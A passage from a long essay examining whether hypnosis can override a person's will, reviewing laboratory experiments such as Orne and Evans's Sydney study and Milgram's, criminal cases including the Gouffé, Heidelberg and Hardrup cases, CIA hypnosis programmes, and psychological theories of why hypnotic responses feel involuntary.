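Orne's manner made more difference than hypnosis did. When he took it for granted that unhypnotised students would obey, five of six put a hand in the acid and threw what appeared to be acid at a man's face. When he seemed to expect a refusal, one of six did. Even that count may be too high because, according to his assistant's notes, Orne often pressed groups harder than he meant to when he expected them to refuse.

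The university staff are at first the most puzzling group, because they were best placed to guess that a colleague would not maim them, yet nothing the experimenters said could get them to touch the coin. Orne and Evans's explanation is that the staff felt free to say no because they had not signed up as subjects and dealt with the experimenters as equals. Rowland's forty-two visitors may have refused for a similar reason.

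The experimenters interviewed every participant afterwards. Those who had obeyed mostly said that they had found the tasks repugnant and felt strong emotions, but had been sure they would come to no harm because responsible scientists were in charge. Nobody had suspected the glass beforehand, but they thought that somebody must have milked the snake of its venom or pulled its fangs. They also thought that the acid was fake, and some still believed this as they put a hand into it. They expected that Evans would duck or jump into a nearby tub of water, or that the glass they had found earlier would be back in place. One person decided that Evans was not there and that mirrors had produced his image.

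One weakness of these interviews is that people who have just thrown acid at someone have a good reason to say they knew it was safe. But Evans was in fact safe and the glass was there, and the participants could have inferred this from what a university would allow. The Sydney experiment therefore fails the second part of the test for an override, that the person believes in the consequences. It also fails the third, since people who had not been hypnotised did the same things.

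### How much the simulators prove

Orne and Evans tested only six simulators and ran no significance tests, though for their purpose they hardly needed to. If only 60 per cent of simulators in general would go this far, a group of six would all do so less than one time in twenty. Compliance among people faking hypnosis is therefore probably high, at least under this procedure and among students like these.

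The simulators are not a perfect match for the hypnotised group, however. They were selected because hypnosis does not work on them. They also had a motive that the others lacked, because they could please Evans only by deceiving Orne, and a dare of that sort might make someone willing to do a great deal. Orne (1971), in *The simulation of hypnosis*, calls the comparison a "quasi-control". The ordinary waking group in Sydney is a useful further comparison because they had nobody to fool and still did nearly as much as the simulators.

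The simulators hesitated longer over the snake than the hypnotised students did and had more trouble getting the coin out, but they threw the acid more violently. Some threw the dish along with the liquid, whereas the hypnotised students sometimes failed to splash Evans at all. Evans judged these differences himself, knowing which students were hypnotised and having been the target of the throws.

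Once the experimenters had lifted their amnesia, the retested students said that under hypnosis they had felt passive and had not much cared what would happen or what safeguards there were. The same tasks disturbed them more when they were awake. Hypnosis may make people less anxious about a frightening request, even if it doesn't change whether they comply. The evidence for this is thin, because the experimenter had pressed the students to obey on the first day and had half invited them to refuse on the second.

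Orne and Evans write that "no conclusions can be drawn" from the Sydney experiment about whether hypnosis could induce antisocial behaviour, so it does not show that hypnosis is harmless. All six simulators did everything they were asked to do, so the hypnotised students could not have done more. Even if hypnosis doubled a person's willingness to hurt others, this experiment could not have detected it.

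The experiment did remove the best evidence for the other side, which was Rowland's and Young's apparent demonstrations that hypnotised people would do what unhypnotised people would not. The difference turned out to depend on how the experimenter had asked. Sixty years later, some writers still cite the older evidence without acknowledging this. Wójcik describes an experiment in which hypnotised people threw what they thought was nitric acid at an assistant, who once forgot to switch the containers and was hit with real acid, but does not mention that people pretending to be hypnotised throw it too.

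Wójcik's simplest argument is that if a person can be talked into a crime without hypnosis, a hypnotist can surely get them to commit one too. That is probably true, but the hypnosis itself may then be adding nothing.

### Obedience without hypnosis

Soon after the Sydney sessions, the psychologist Stanley Milgram published the best-known experiments on how far people will go to obey a scientist, which did not involve hypnosis. Each participant drew straws with an actor posing as another volunteer to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the participant was always the teacher. The teacher watched the learner being strapped into a chair with electrodes attached, then had to give him a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The last switches on the panel were labelled "DANGER XXX". No current flowed, but the learner complained, cursed,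 screamed, begged to stop and finally seemed to pass out. In one version, he had mentioned a bad heart.

Milgram asked forty psychiatrists to predict how many people in his obedience experiments would continue to the highest shock. They predicted about one in a thousand. In Orne's summary of the results, between 30 and 66 per cent did.

Hypnosis research had been relying on predictions of this kind. Rowland and Young were trusting common sense when they said that no normal person would pick up a rattlesnake or throw acid, and forty psychiatrists had now shown how poorly common sense predicts such behaviour. People also tend to say no when asked whether they *would* do something, but Orne notes that telling them to do it, in a voice that assumes they will, is different.

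If Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, they came closer to having their will overridden than anyone in the hypnosis laboratories. An office worker who resents a pointless report still accepts that managers set the tasks, but many of Milgram's participants would surely have said beforehand that they would never torture a stranger over a memory test. The experimenter had no weapon and offered no bribe, and only told them to continue.

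What the results show depends on what the participants believed. Orne thought that an experimenter who calmly tells someone to go on also implies that it is all right to do so, despite the screams. On that view the participants, like the Sydney students, trusted a scientist to prevent any real harm. Orne admitted that the results were hard to interpret. Either way, between a third and 70 per cent of people stopped before the end, so the method was far from irresistible. The rest continued because of the authority of a scientist in a laboratory, and anyone claiming that hypnosis has a special power must first account for the effect of that authority.

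### Why no result could settle the old argument

Orne thought the traditional question was badly put, because Wells and Erickson could each explain away any result. Defenders of the nineteenth-century version of Erickson's position, that nobody under hypnosis acts against their basic moral sentiments, could do the same, because they inferred a subject's morals from what the subject did.

Wells would say that the Sydney student who panicked at the gecko was not hypnotised deeply enough. Erickson would say that the five who threw acid at Evans had a hidden wish to do so. No result could prove either explanation wrong, so neither helps predict what the next student will do.

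Both sides could make their claims easier to test. A supporter of Wells could say in advance which signs show that hypnosis is deep enough, then accept any refusal by a person who shows those signs as evidence against the claim. A supporter of Erickson could find out beforehand what each person objects to. Orne also proposed a better question, which is whether a hypnotist can get people to do something under hypnosis that the same hypnotist, in the same relationship with them, could not get them to do without it. Evidence could support either answer. A yes would not prove an override, because hypnosis might slightly increase a friend's influence without making it irresistible, but anyone who claims an override must first show that the answer is yes.

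The harder problem is that subjects expect a laboratory to be safe. Orne asks us to imagine an experimenter who holds out a capsule, warns the subject that it is a deadly poison, and then tells the subject to swallow it. The experimenter might be joking, or testing whether the subject is sane. But if he makes it plain that he really does want the capsule swallowed, the subject can only conclude that it isn't poisonous or that there is an antidote in the next room, because no responsible scientist poisons volunteers. Stronger insistence therefore gives the subject more reason to think the capsule is safe.

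For a convincing test, the experimenter therefore has to press people hard enough that their will might be overridden, but the pressing also reassures them. Hypnotising them first doesn't solve this problem. Orne and Evans reported that they had still not found a task that was safe to request but that people would refuse when the experimenter clearly expected them to comply. They doubted that a laboratory could ever answer the question.

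The obvious solution is to keep people from knowing they are in an experiment, but this is very hard to do ethically if the act is a serious crime. As a partial solution, Orne suggested using a hypnotist with little prestige who appears to have something important to gain, so that the subject can't explain the request as harmless scientific curiosity. The experimenter would still have to show that the same people refuse when they are awake. Orne also mentions a more practical danger, which is that if people will do almost anything for a scientist, a criminal could pose as one. He correctly classes this as trickery.

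### Attempts to get around the problem

The psychologist Milton Kline came closest to getting a hypnotised subject to commit a real offence. According to Orne, a lawyer who had volunteered for a study of hypnosis and the law exposed himself in what seemed to be a public place. The police had helped to keep the public away, presumably without the lawyer's knowledge. The act could have ended his career, so it is more convincing evidence than the theft of a dollar.

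Orne's earlier account describes five hypnotists. It appears to concern the same case but does not name the offence. Because of strong feelings about the offence, one hypnotist could not get the subject to commit it and left the study. Of the other four, only the hypnotist who already had a relationship with the subject succeeded with a direct suggestion. If hypnosis itself had made the subject comply, the hypnotist's identity should have mattered much less.

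Nobody found out whether the same friend could have persuaded the lawyer without hypnosis. The lawyer had an interest in the legal question the experiment was meant to answer, and he wasn't particularly upset when Kline lifted his amnesia about six months later. Orne called the case striking but not proof. It is better evidence of a real act than Rowland's or Young's experiments, but one willing volunteer with no control condition cannot show that hypnosis caused the act or that it would work on other people.

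In the early 1970s, according to Heap's *Hypnosis and Will* (2025), experimenters asked hypnotised people to carry out acts that included slander, theft, sexual advances and dealing in heroin. Coe, Kobayashi and Howard published the heroin study in 1973. Unlike handling a snake behind glass, a drug deal looks like a crime that could have consequences outside the laboratory, but a participant who suspects an experiment can still assume that the powder is fake and that the police know about it. Heap reports that a significant number of hypnotised people complied in the experiments of this era, and that people who were only pretending to be hypnotised were equally likely to comply.

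A cleverer solution was to choose acts that no safety measure can undo. In *Testing the Coercive Power of Hypnosis*, Parrish, Duane and colleagues (1975) asked hypnotically susceptible people and simulators to cut up an American flag and mutilate a Bible. Someone who trusts the experimenter may be sure that the snake has no venom, but that trust can't keep a Bible from being damaged. If they think damaging it is wrong, the presence of a responsible scientist doesn't make it less wrong. An experiment that uses such an act can much more easily pass the second part of the test, which nearly all other experimenters failed.

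A quarter of all the participants refused one act or the other. Earlier research had lacked such refusals, and when everybody obeys, an experiment can't show whether hypnosis adds any power. Some refusals are needed so that experimenters can compare how many people refuse in each group. Parrish and colleagues concluded that researchers could test the power of hypnosis with objectionable acts, as distinct from dangerous or criminal ones, but they drew no conclusion about that power from their own figures.

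The three-quarters who did both things are harder to interpret. Some may not have minded. An atheist might see the Bible as an ordinary book, and many Americans in 1975 had mixed feelings about the flag. To address this, an experimenter could survey people about such acts weeks earlier, with no visible connection to hypnosis, and then test only those who said they would never do them. Even then, participants might decide that a good cause, such as science, excuses the damage. That would be persuasion, and it would presumably affect simulators too.

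Heap thinks these experiments were not very good, perhaps partly because the ethics were so awkward, and he seems to be right. Some hypnotists he has met repeat Wells's argument that the researchers were not skilled enough, and say they could do better themselves. They could support this quite easily by getting hypnotised people to do something that simulators facing the same hypnotist would refuse to do.

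None of these studies showed that hypnosis can override a person's will. Wagstaff (2008), in *Hypnosis and the Law*, reports that most researchers no longer believe hypnosis turns people into automatons, though much of the public still does. The experiments justify abandoning that belief, mostly because its supporters never produced the evidence for it. They do much less to show that such control is impossible.

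Orne thought hypnosis works rather like a drink or two. A small amount of alcohol often loosens people up far more than its chemical effects can explain, because "I am drunk" is an excuse that they and their friends will accept. "I was hypnotised" could serve the same purpose. It might lead someone to do something they half wanted to do, or give a hypnotist the nerve to ask for it. Orne expected it to be less effective than pressure from a group of friends.

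## Court cases and secret programmes outside the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters could not let anyone come to real harm. Criminals and intelligence agencies have taken less care to avoid harm, so court records and agency files are good places to look for proof that hypnosis can override a person's will.

### The Gouffé murder

The Nancy and Salpêtrière schools argued about hypnotic crime throughout the 1880s. Bernheim, at Nancy, believed that hypnotists had used suggestion to bring about real murders. Charcot and his student Georges Gilles de la Tourette thought that only hysterics could enter full hypnosis, and that even they would not act against their nature. Bogousslavsky, Walusinski and Veyrunes explain in *Crime, Hysteria and Belle Époque Hypnotism* (2009) that Charcot and Gilles de la Tourette made an exception for rape and possibly for theft. In the state they called lethargy,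 a hypnotised woman lay limp and a man could attack her. But the attacker has not made her do anything, so this is not an override.

Neither school had much reliable evidence from real crimes. Liégeois collected cases that had come before French courts since 1830, but Orne found the reports of that period very hard to evaluate. One of them reminded him of a witchcraft trial. In that case, a dentist in Rouen named Lévy went to prison for ten years for assaulting a girl who was in a "magnetic sleep", while her mother was present and noticed nothing.

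Both schools also relied on staged crimes, like those of Janet's patient, who used rubber daggers but woke when told to undress. Gilles de la Tourette criticised Liégeois for using fake weapons, though he had done much the same himself. He told one hypnotised patient that a ruler was a gun and that she would shoot a junior doctor after waking. She did, and calmly explained that the doctor had treated her badly. Another patient, Blanche Wittman, offered a man supposedly poisoned beer in front of an audience and let him kiss her in exchange for drinking it. She admitted nothing during a pretend murder inquiry. Everyone involved in these performances worked or lived in the same hospital, and nobody was in danger.

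A murder in 1889 gave the two schools a real case to argue about. Gabrielle Bompard invited a bailiff named Gouffé to her apartment, sat on his knees and playfully slipped the belt of her dressing gown around his neck. She then hooked the belt to a cord. Her lover, Michel Eyraud, pulled the other end from behind a curtain and hanged Gouffé. They found no money, put the body in a trunk and abandoned it near Lyon.

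Bompard's lawyer argued that Eyraud had hypnotised her into planning and carrying out the murder. Bernheim agreed, but he had broken his leg, so Liégeois went to the trial in his place and described his experiments with fake weapons. Three medical experts who shared the views of the Salpêtrière school rebutted his argument. They found that Bompard was intelligent and had no mental disease but lacked any moral sense. The court sentenced her to twenty years in prison, and Eyraud was guillotined.

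The defence's best evidence was that a doctor had hypnotised Bompard several times in jail. This shows that she could be hypnotised, but not that Eyraud had hypnotised her, still less that she would otherwise have refused to help. She was his lover, hoped to share the money, and had bought the trunk in London beforehand.

People also blamed hypnosis for things that had nothing to do with it. In 1893 a former patient named Rose Kamper-Lecoq came to Gilles de la Tourette's home and asked for money, saying that hypnotism had altered her will. When he refused, she shot him in the head, wounding him superficially. She later claimed that someone had hypnotised her from a distance. She was delusional, and the authorities sent her to an asylum.

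### The Heidelberg trial

*Negotiating Free Will*, by the historian Kauders, says German courts first took up the question in Munich in 1894. A healer named Czynski had treated a baroness for headaches and stomach aches, become intimate with her and gone through a sham wedding. Three of the four experts were convinced that he had hypnotised her. The fourth, a neurologist, said she had simply fallen in love, and warned that otherwise any attempt to make a woman fall in love would become a crime. The jury acquitted Czynski of the sexual offence, but he got three years for forging documents and for the sham wedding.

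The Heidelberg court reached the opposite conclusion in 1936. In 1927 a seventeen-year-old whom Kauders calls Alice E. met Franz Walter on a train and told him her stomach hurt. He said he could cure her. Over the next seven years she paid him 3,000 marks, had sex with him and with other men, tried several times to murder her husband, and attempted suicide. Her husband eventually went to the police. The court found that Walter and an accomplice had sexually abused her while she had no will of her own, and had incited her to crimes she failed to complete. It sentenced Walter to ten years in prison and the accomplice to four.

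According to Orne, the court instead convicted Walter of grand larceny and of practising medicine without a licence. Kauders is probably more reliable on the verdict because he studied the trial and the arguments around it in detail. If he is right, a court once accepted that hypnosis had taken away a person's will.

But the court relied almost entirely on one expert, the neurologist Ludwig Mayer, who had already published a textbook on hypnosis. Mayer believed that Alice E. had two separate wills, two memories and two levels of consciousness. Most academics who commented on the case doubted him. The psychiatrist Hans Bürger-Prinz pointed out that hypnosis was a popular excuse for embarrassing sexual behaviour, and asked why, if Walter had such control, every attempt at murder or suicide had failed. Another critic thought Alice E. was sexually dependent on Walter, a possibility Mayer never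 mentioned. Orne adds that the only evidence that Walter had suggested the murders was her own word.

The repeated failures are hard to explain if Walter controlled her. She may have resisted a compulsion each time, or she may never have fully meant to kill her husband. Either way, Walter did not get the death he wanted. He did get money and sex for years, but fraudulent healers have often obtained both without hypnosis.

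### The Hardrup case

On 29 March 1951 Palle Hardrup tried to rob a bank in Copenhagen and shot two of its staff dead. He had robbed a bank before and given the money to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, a friend from prison. The psychiatrist Paul Reiter examined Hardrup and concluded that Nielsen had used hypnosis to control him. This is the most serious case in the literature. *A book review of Reiter, Antisocial or criminal acts and hypnosis* (Orne, 1960) called Reiter's book probably the best single study of a crime involving hypnosis.

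Hardrup was in prison for collaborating with the Germans during the occupation of Denmark when he met Nielsen. He was disillusioned and depressed at the time. They shared a cell, worked in the same shop and experimented with yoga and trances. During one session Nielsen announced that Hardrup's guardian spirit was speaking through him. Speaking as the spirit, Nielsen told Hardrup that this was his last reincarnation and that he would be damned forever if he disobeyed. Hardrup began to hear and see the spirit even when Nielsen was away.

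The spirit's demands grew slowly. In prison Hardrup broke off his other relationships, gave Nielsen his watch and became a vegetarian, which let Nielsen eat his meat ration. After their release he married a woman Nielsen had chosen, and before the wedding he pressed her to sleep with Nielsen. He handed over most of his salary. In their sessions Nielsen had him rehearse crimes in his imagination, including killing his mother. The bank robberies were supposed to pay for an armed group that would unite Scandinavia.

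Sources disagree about the verdict. Orne wrote that the Danish courts declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the crime. But the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), on Nielsen's complaint to the European human rights institutions, records that he received a life sentence for planning and instigating the robberies by various means, including hypnosis. The court therefore treated hypnosis as part of what Nielsen did, but did not have to decide whether Hardrup would have robbed the banks without it. It found Hardrup insane and detained him indefinitely.

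Reiter thought that without hypnosis all the other influences "would have been in vain". His evidence for this was weak. He barely met Nielsen, and he relied mainly on what Hardrup told him under hypnosis, partly because he had given Hardrup the suggestion that he could not lie. Orne objected that people can break such suggestions. Nielsen had repeatedly given Hardrup the suggestion that nobody else could hypnotise him, yet Reiter did. Nielsen, the supposed mastermind, was of low average intelligence, while Hardrup was highly intelligent. Orne thought the two men shared a delusion, and that hypnosis let Hardrup hide his own motives from himself.

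Even if every detail in Reiter's book is true, the case does not meet the definition of an override. Nielsen influenced Hardrup through deception and fear, over a period of years. Hardrup believed that a spirit was giving him orders and that he would be damned if he refused.

### No case without a long relationship

Orne found only three fairly well-documented cases when he reviewed the criminal literature in 1962. Besides the Heidelberg and Copenhagen cases, there was one involving a German schoolteacher whose neighbour was said to have hypnotised him over five years, beginning in 1921. The neighbour took his money, stole his belongings, and had him make inflated insurance claims and then confess to fraud. To test his power, the neighbour also suggested that the teacher would shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and believed it was an accident.

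Orne thought this case was in some ways the most convincing of the three. The teacher was shy, far from home and had recently lost his father, and the neighbour, who was thirteen years older, visited every day. Loneliness might explain why the teacher gave away money, but not why he would shoot himself. Orne considered whether the teacher wanted to suffer or to escape his situation, and found neither explanation fully convincing. If the story is accurate, it comes closer to an override than anything else in the court records.

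But the story may not be accurate. The teacher began to suspect hypnosis only after his arrest, when a warden mentioned that the neighbour had boasted of it. A doctor named Kroner then hypnotised him and got him to recall the sessions. As Orne notes, people often invent memories under hypnosis without realising it, and sometimes lie. By then the teacher also wanted to overturn his conviction, and he could easily have reinterpreted an accidental shooting as something the hypnotist had commanded.

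All three cases involved a long and intense relationship, and Orne could find no case without one. Anyone can learn to hypnotise a responsive person from a book, and plenty of fortune-tellers and fake healers have done so. If hypnosis could make strangers commit crimes, the police should have seen many such crimes by 1962. Orne concluded that nobody had shown that, without a close relationship, a hypnotist could trick someone into hypnosis and then compel them to act for the hypnotist's benefit.

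Some cases may never have come to light. A good hypnotist would suggest amnesia, and the schoolteacher might never have suspected anything if his neighbour had kept quiet. But hypnotists who exploit strangers would have to be careful every time, and amnesia often fails, so a few should have been caught by now.

Orne's finding leaves open what hypnosis adds within a close relationship. Lovers, gurus and cellmates have talked people into crimes without it. Only the comparison Orne proposed, of the same relationship with and without hypnosis, could show whether hypnosis helps, and no court case has provided one. The relationship is the better explanation for now, because we already know that relationships alone can lead people to commit crimes. This also matters for machines that talk to the same person every day.

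### Three hypnotists who went into therapy

In 1972 Milton Kline, who had earlier persuaded a lawyer to expose himself, reported on three hypnotists who had described in therapy how they abused their skills. One, a doctor, used hypnosis to seduce his patients. Another, a student, used it to help him sexually abuse children. The third, also a doctor, enjoyed the feeling of power. He had told a patient under hypnosis not to eat between meals, and she ate anyway. Furious, he suggested that if she disobeyed him again she would kill her pet dog. She disobeyed again, killed the dog and had a psychotic breakdown.

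These confessions are in one way better evidence than the trials, because the hypnotists had no obvious reason to blame hypnosis for someone else's behaviour. But they had enjoyed their power, which gave them a reason to exaggerate it.

Orne replied that all of these events could be explained without hypnosis. Patients often develop strong feelings for their therapists, and some therapists exploit them. He suspected that the student was good at choosing his victims. Orne thought that the woman with the dog had mixed feelings about her doctor and ate between meals partly to provoke him. The doctor's threat showed his anger and perhaps implied that he would stop seeing her. Orne suspected that she might have reacted the same way to an equally unwise doctor who had never heard of hypnosis.

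Orne's explanation of the dog's death is open to the same objection he made against Erickson, because he worked out the woman's hidden motives after learning what she had done. A simpler and stronger point in his favour is that she had disobeyed the harmless suggestion about snacks, and did so again when the penalty was her dog's life. If hypnosis compelled her to kill an animal she presumably loved, it is strange that it could not stop her snacking.

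He did accept that hypnosis could embolden the abusers themselves, so he thought belief in its power was a danger to courts as well as patients. John Watkins, who had staged the wartime experiments with soldiers, worried that if courts rejected the idea of hypnotic compulsion, a hypnotist could escape punishment for a crime that someone else carried out. Orne answered that the law could already punish the hypnotist as an accomplice, whether or not hypnosis had caused the crime. For the same reason, a conviction is weak evidence of what hypnosis can do.

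### The CIA's experiments

The CIA had more money than any of these people and was willing to break the law, and it was also frightened. In the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?*, the historian Rebecca Lemov describes how a Hungarian cardinal and then American airmen captured in Korea made strange public confessions, looking as if in a trance. When 21 American prisoners chose to stay in China, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, said they had been converted against their will.

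The agency had already begun its own research in 1950 with a programme called BLUEBIRD. It renamed the programme ARTICHOKE in 1951 and added the much larger MKULTRA in 1953. In a 1952 ARTICHOKE memo, the agency asked whether it could control a person so completely that he would do its bidding against his will, and even against his instinct for self-preservation.

John Marks, a former State Department officer, obtained thousands of pages of CIA files and described them in his 1979 book *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"*. Morse Allen, a security official who had taken a four-day course with a stage hypnotist, did much of the early hypnosis work. He practised on CIA secretaries and got them to take secret files and pass them to strangers.

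In February 1954 Allen hypnotised two secretaries. He told one to stay asleep until he woke her. He told the other to try to wake her friend and, if she failed, to become so angry that she would kill her friend. He had left a pistol nearby, which was unloaded, though she had no way of knowing this. The second secretary had said earlier that she was afraid of guns, but she picked up the pistol, pointed it at her friend and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing and denied that she would ever shoot anyone.

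This apparent override has the same flaw as Rowland's rattlesnake experiment. A CIA secretary could reasonably assume that a CIA official would not let her murder a colleague in the office, and nobody asked an unhypnotised secretary to do the same. Marks reports that Allen himself thought he had shown only that an impressionable young volunteer would follow an order from a legitimate authority when she might have sensed that nothing terrible would happen.

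Allen wanted a real test, and nearly got one that year. CIA officers proposed to seize a foreign official at a social event, hypnotise him and have him attempt an assassination, so that the police would arrest him and remove him from the scene. The ARTICHOKE team saw that they had no dependable way of hypnotising an unwilling man and would have him for only a short time. They offered to try anyway, because it hardly mattered to them whether the attempt succeeded, but the operation never took place.

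Under MKULTRA, the agency paid university researchers instead. Eight of the programme's 149 subprojects dealt with hypnosis. One early set of experiments, on about a hundred people, tested whether hypnosis could create anxiety, improve memory or affect a lie detector test. These goals were modest compared with the agency's aim of controlling assassins. The researcher, Alden Sears, later reported that the remaining experiments could not be done at a university.

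John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked for the CIA, told the Senate in 1977 that by the early 1960s the agency had come to believe that the Communists had brainwashed prisoners through isolation and prolonged stress, and had not needed any exotic technique. Such coercion requires holding the person captive.

### Would the CIA have used a method that worked?

Sceptics can argue that the CIA's failure is good evidence against hypnotic control. The agency badly wanted such control, had years to look for it and had few scruples. If the agency had found a working method, it would have used it, and some sign of that use would have appeared by now.

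The missing records weaken this argument. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had the MKULTRA files destroyed. The surviving records are mostly financial paperwork that was stored elsewhere, and they show what the agency paid for much better than what it learned. The CIA would also have had good reason to keep any success secret. The surviving records do not describe a thorough search either. Allen never ran his decisive test, and Sears could not run his at a university, so the CIA may have failed to find a method partly because it did not look very hard.

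Still, destroying the MKULTRA files did not destroy evidence from other sources. The Soviet Union had the same motive to find a method of control and kept its own archives, and criminals have had much longer to discover one. Intelligence agencies also went on recruiting spies in the usual ways. In the 1980s and 1990s the Soviet Union and then Russia paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames more than two million dollars for secrets, which would have been unnecessary if a hypnotist could have obtained them for free.

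This argument works best against a cheap method that works on most people, because many people would have wanted one and it would have been hard to keep secret. It is much weaker against a method that takes months and works on one person in fifty. Charcot noted in 1890 that suitable subjects were scarce and slow to train, and that they might still refuse. He added that his own subjects usually had a fit of hysterics if the intended victim failed to turn up at the appointed hour. A spy agency could therefore know how to produce such an assassin and still have good reason to hire someone else.

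## Why hypnotic responses feel involuntary, and whether they can be resisted

Nobody has produced a clear case of hypnosis overriding a person's will, whether in a laboratory, a court or a spy agency. Some hypnotised people are surely only playing along, but highly suggestible people can do things that are hard to fake, and they usually report that their responses happened by themselves. The psychologist Amanda Barnier calls this feeling a "break in authorship" in Cosmic Pancakes' *AMANDA BARNIER INTERVIEW*. If the feeling is accurate, hypnosis already takes away people's control over an arm or a perception, and Wells was wrong only about how much control it can take away.

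### What suggestion can change

Some of the best evidence comes from the Stroop task. People see a word such as RED printed in blue and have to report the colour of the print. They respond more slowly than they do to a neutral word such as SHIP, because skilled readers take in a word's meaning whether they want to or not. Psychologists call the extra time Stroop interference.

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they slow down when the word spells a different colour. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues gave highly suggestible people a posthypnotic suggestion that the words would look like a meaningless foreign script, and this interference shrank. Several independent laboratories have since found the same effect, according to *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?* by Palfi, Parris and colleagues, and a meta-analysis found that the suggestion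 cuts the interference roughly in half. People with low suggestibility don't show this improvement. Faster responses are much harder to fake than a report that the words looked meaningless.

Raz's team tested whether participants were squinting or looking away from the word, and found that the effect persisted when they could do neither. Palfi and colleagues found that, unlike the suggestion, squinting and looking away do not speed up responses to the clashing words. Participants still seem to process the words' meaning to some extent. Oddly, a suggestion that they would lose the ability to read did not reduce the interference.

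Highly suggestible people show the effect even when they hear the suggestion without a hypnotic induction, so it can't depend on a trance. The suggestion also gives people more control than they usually have, because it helps them ignore the word they are trying to ignore.

Pain relief is the most useful effect in practice, since people can't normally stop a pain just by wanting to. Sanger and Pietras list pain management among the uses of hypnosis with the best-developed evidence. They cite an umbrella review of 49 meta-analyses published since 2000, which covered 261 separate studies of hypnosis for pain and other problems. More than half of the estimated effects were medium or large, but the studies varied widely in method and quality. As with the Stroop task, a suggestion can work without any induction, and some highly suggestible people get dramatic pain relief this way. Researchers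 disagree about whether hypnotic suggestion relieves people's pain more than their own deliberate efforts would.

Suggestions can change what people want. Zahedi and colleagues report that after posthypnotic suggestions to prefer healthy food, participants' choices shifted towards it and they rejected unhealthy items faster. Choosing food involves the will more than naming colours does. But few people would, on reflection, object to preferring healthier food, and a doctor's warning can also change what someone chooses to eat.

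Researchers have also scanned people's brains while a suggestion took away their sense of control. In *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* (Deeley, Walsh and colleagues, 2013), highly suggestible people held a joystick while lying in a scanner. Every three seconds a recorded voice told them either to rest or to move the joystick once right and once left. In one condition they moved it normally under hypnosis. In another, the hypnotist told them that their hand would move "all by itself" and that they would feel no control over when it moved. After each block they rated their control from 0, meaning they had no part in starting or guiding the movement, to 10, meaning they alone had done so.

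When participants lost their sense of control, activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, was less closely linked to activity in the regions that carry them out. When the hypnotist also suggested that they would not notice the movement, parts of the brain involved in sensing the body were less active. These results make it less likely that people were only saying what the hypnotist wanted to hear. But they come from just eleven people, and Deeley and colleagues had already excluded seven candidates whose sense of control didn't reliably change.

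The supposedly uncontrolled hand movements also followed the instructions the experimenters had given beforehand. The hand moved after the word "move", went right and then left, and kept hold of the joystick. It moved about as far as it did when people moved it on purpose. The experimenters didn't ask anyone to try to keep the hand still, so the scans can't show whether participants could have done so.

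### Explanations of the feeling

Any theory of hypnosis has to explain how someone's arm can rise without them feeling that they raised it. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the person did raise it.

In Ernest Hilgard's neo-dissociation theory, an executive part of the mind both initiates actions and monitors them. Under hypnosis, an amnesia-like barrier separates these two functions. The person still raises their arm intentionally but is unaware of the intention, and notices only the arm rising. Lush and Dienes (2019) explain in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* that, on this theory, hypnotized people keep control of their actions but experience them differently.

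According to a later theory, dissociated control, the feeling of involuntariness is accurate. Its supporters think hypnosis weakens the executive processes that depend on the brain's frontal lobes. The hypnotist's words can then trigger an action through the system that normally runs habits, much as a driver might turn towards the office on a Saturday out of habit. If this is right, hypnotised people really do lose some control. Even so, it is not obvious how a system that runs habits could make someone commit an unfamiliar crime.

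Lush and Dienes argue that dissociated control conflicts with a large body of evidence that hypnotic responses depend on executive processes. In the Stroop task, for example, ignoring a printed word takes executive control, so people with weak executive processes should do worse, but people do better with the word-blindness suggestion. A supporter of the theory could reply that participants did the task after coming out of hypnosis.

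Social-cognitive theorists such as Nicholas Spanos think no special mechanism is needed to explain why hypnotic responses feel involuntary. People come to a session knowing roughly how a hypnotised person behaves, and they want to have the experience. If told that balloons are lifting their arm, they imagine the balloons, look for any lightness in the wrist and let the arm go up. Then they interpret the movement as something that happened to them, because that is how they expect hypnosis to feel. These theorists point out that, unlike a knee jerk, hypnotic responses serve a purpose, take up attention and change when the person's goals change. Their account doesn't imply that anyone is lying, because people can choose an experience and still really have it, as they do when they buy tickets for a horror film and are frightened by it.

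Irving Kirsch attributed hypnotic responses mainly to expectation. According to his response expectancy theory, someone who firmly expects their arm to rise by itself will tend to experience it that way, much as a person who expects a pill to work may feel better after taking a sugar pill. Cardeña (2019) distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which expectation may be the only cause, from a weak version, in which it is one of several. Multiple studies support the weak version. In one, people who actively worked at the suggestions responded more, even after accounting for their expectations.

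Zoltan Dienes and colleagues tried to combine these ideas in cold control theory. The theory starts from the view that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about being in that state. A person could therefore act on an intention without knowing they have it.

Suppose a hypnotist suggests that a mosquito is buzzing nearby. According to cold control theory, a highly suggestible person hears it by intentionally imagining the buzzing, but mistakenly thinks they don't intend to, so the sound seems to come from outside. A less suggestible person can imagine the mosquito just as well but notices that they are doing it.

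Some evidence supports this. Experimenters have made people more responsive to suggestions by giving them alcohol, or by using magnetic pulses to disrupt a frontal area thought to help people monitor their own minds. Experienced meditators, who practise noticing their intentions, are less hypnotisable than other people. But alcohol impairs much more than self-monitoring, and people who take up meditation may have been less hypnotisable to begin with.

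Dienes and Peter Lush now call the underlying ability phenomenological control. Sanger and Pietras describe it as a capacity to regulate one's own experience in line with one's goals. On this view, the person hearing the suggestion is in control, while the hypnotist provides the words and the occasion.

Zahedi and colleagues offer a more detailed account of what might happen in the brain. When you move deliberately, your brain predicts the sensations that will follow and dampens the actual ones, which helps you recognise the movement as yours. When a hypnotist asks you to imagine balloons lifting your wrist, your brain predicts unusually strongly that your arm will rise. The hypnotist also keeps drawing your attention to the arm, so your brain doesn't dampen the sensations from it. The arm then rises without one of the usual signs that you are moving it.

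An earlier scanning experiment fits this account. The experimenters told six highly suggestible men under hypnosis that a pulley would raise and lower their left arm, but did not turn it on. The men moved the arm themselves, and their brains showed more activity in the cerebellum and the parietal cortex than when they moved it deliberately. Deeley and colleagues point out that the same regions were active when the pulley actually moved the arm. The extra activity might therefore reflect the surprise of an unexpected movement.

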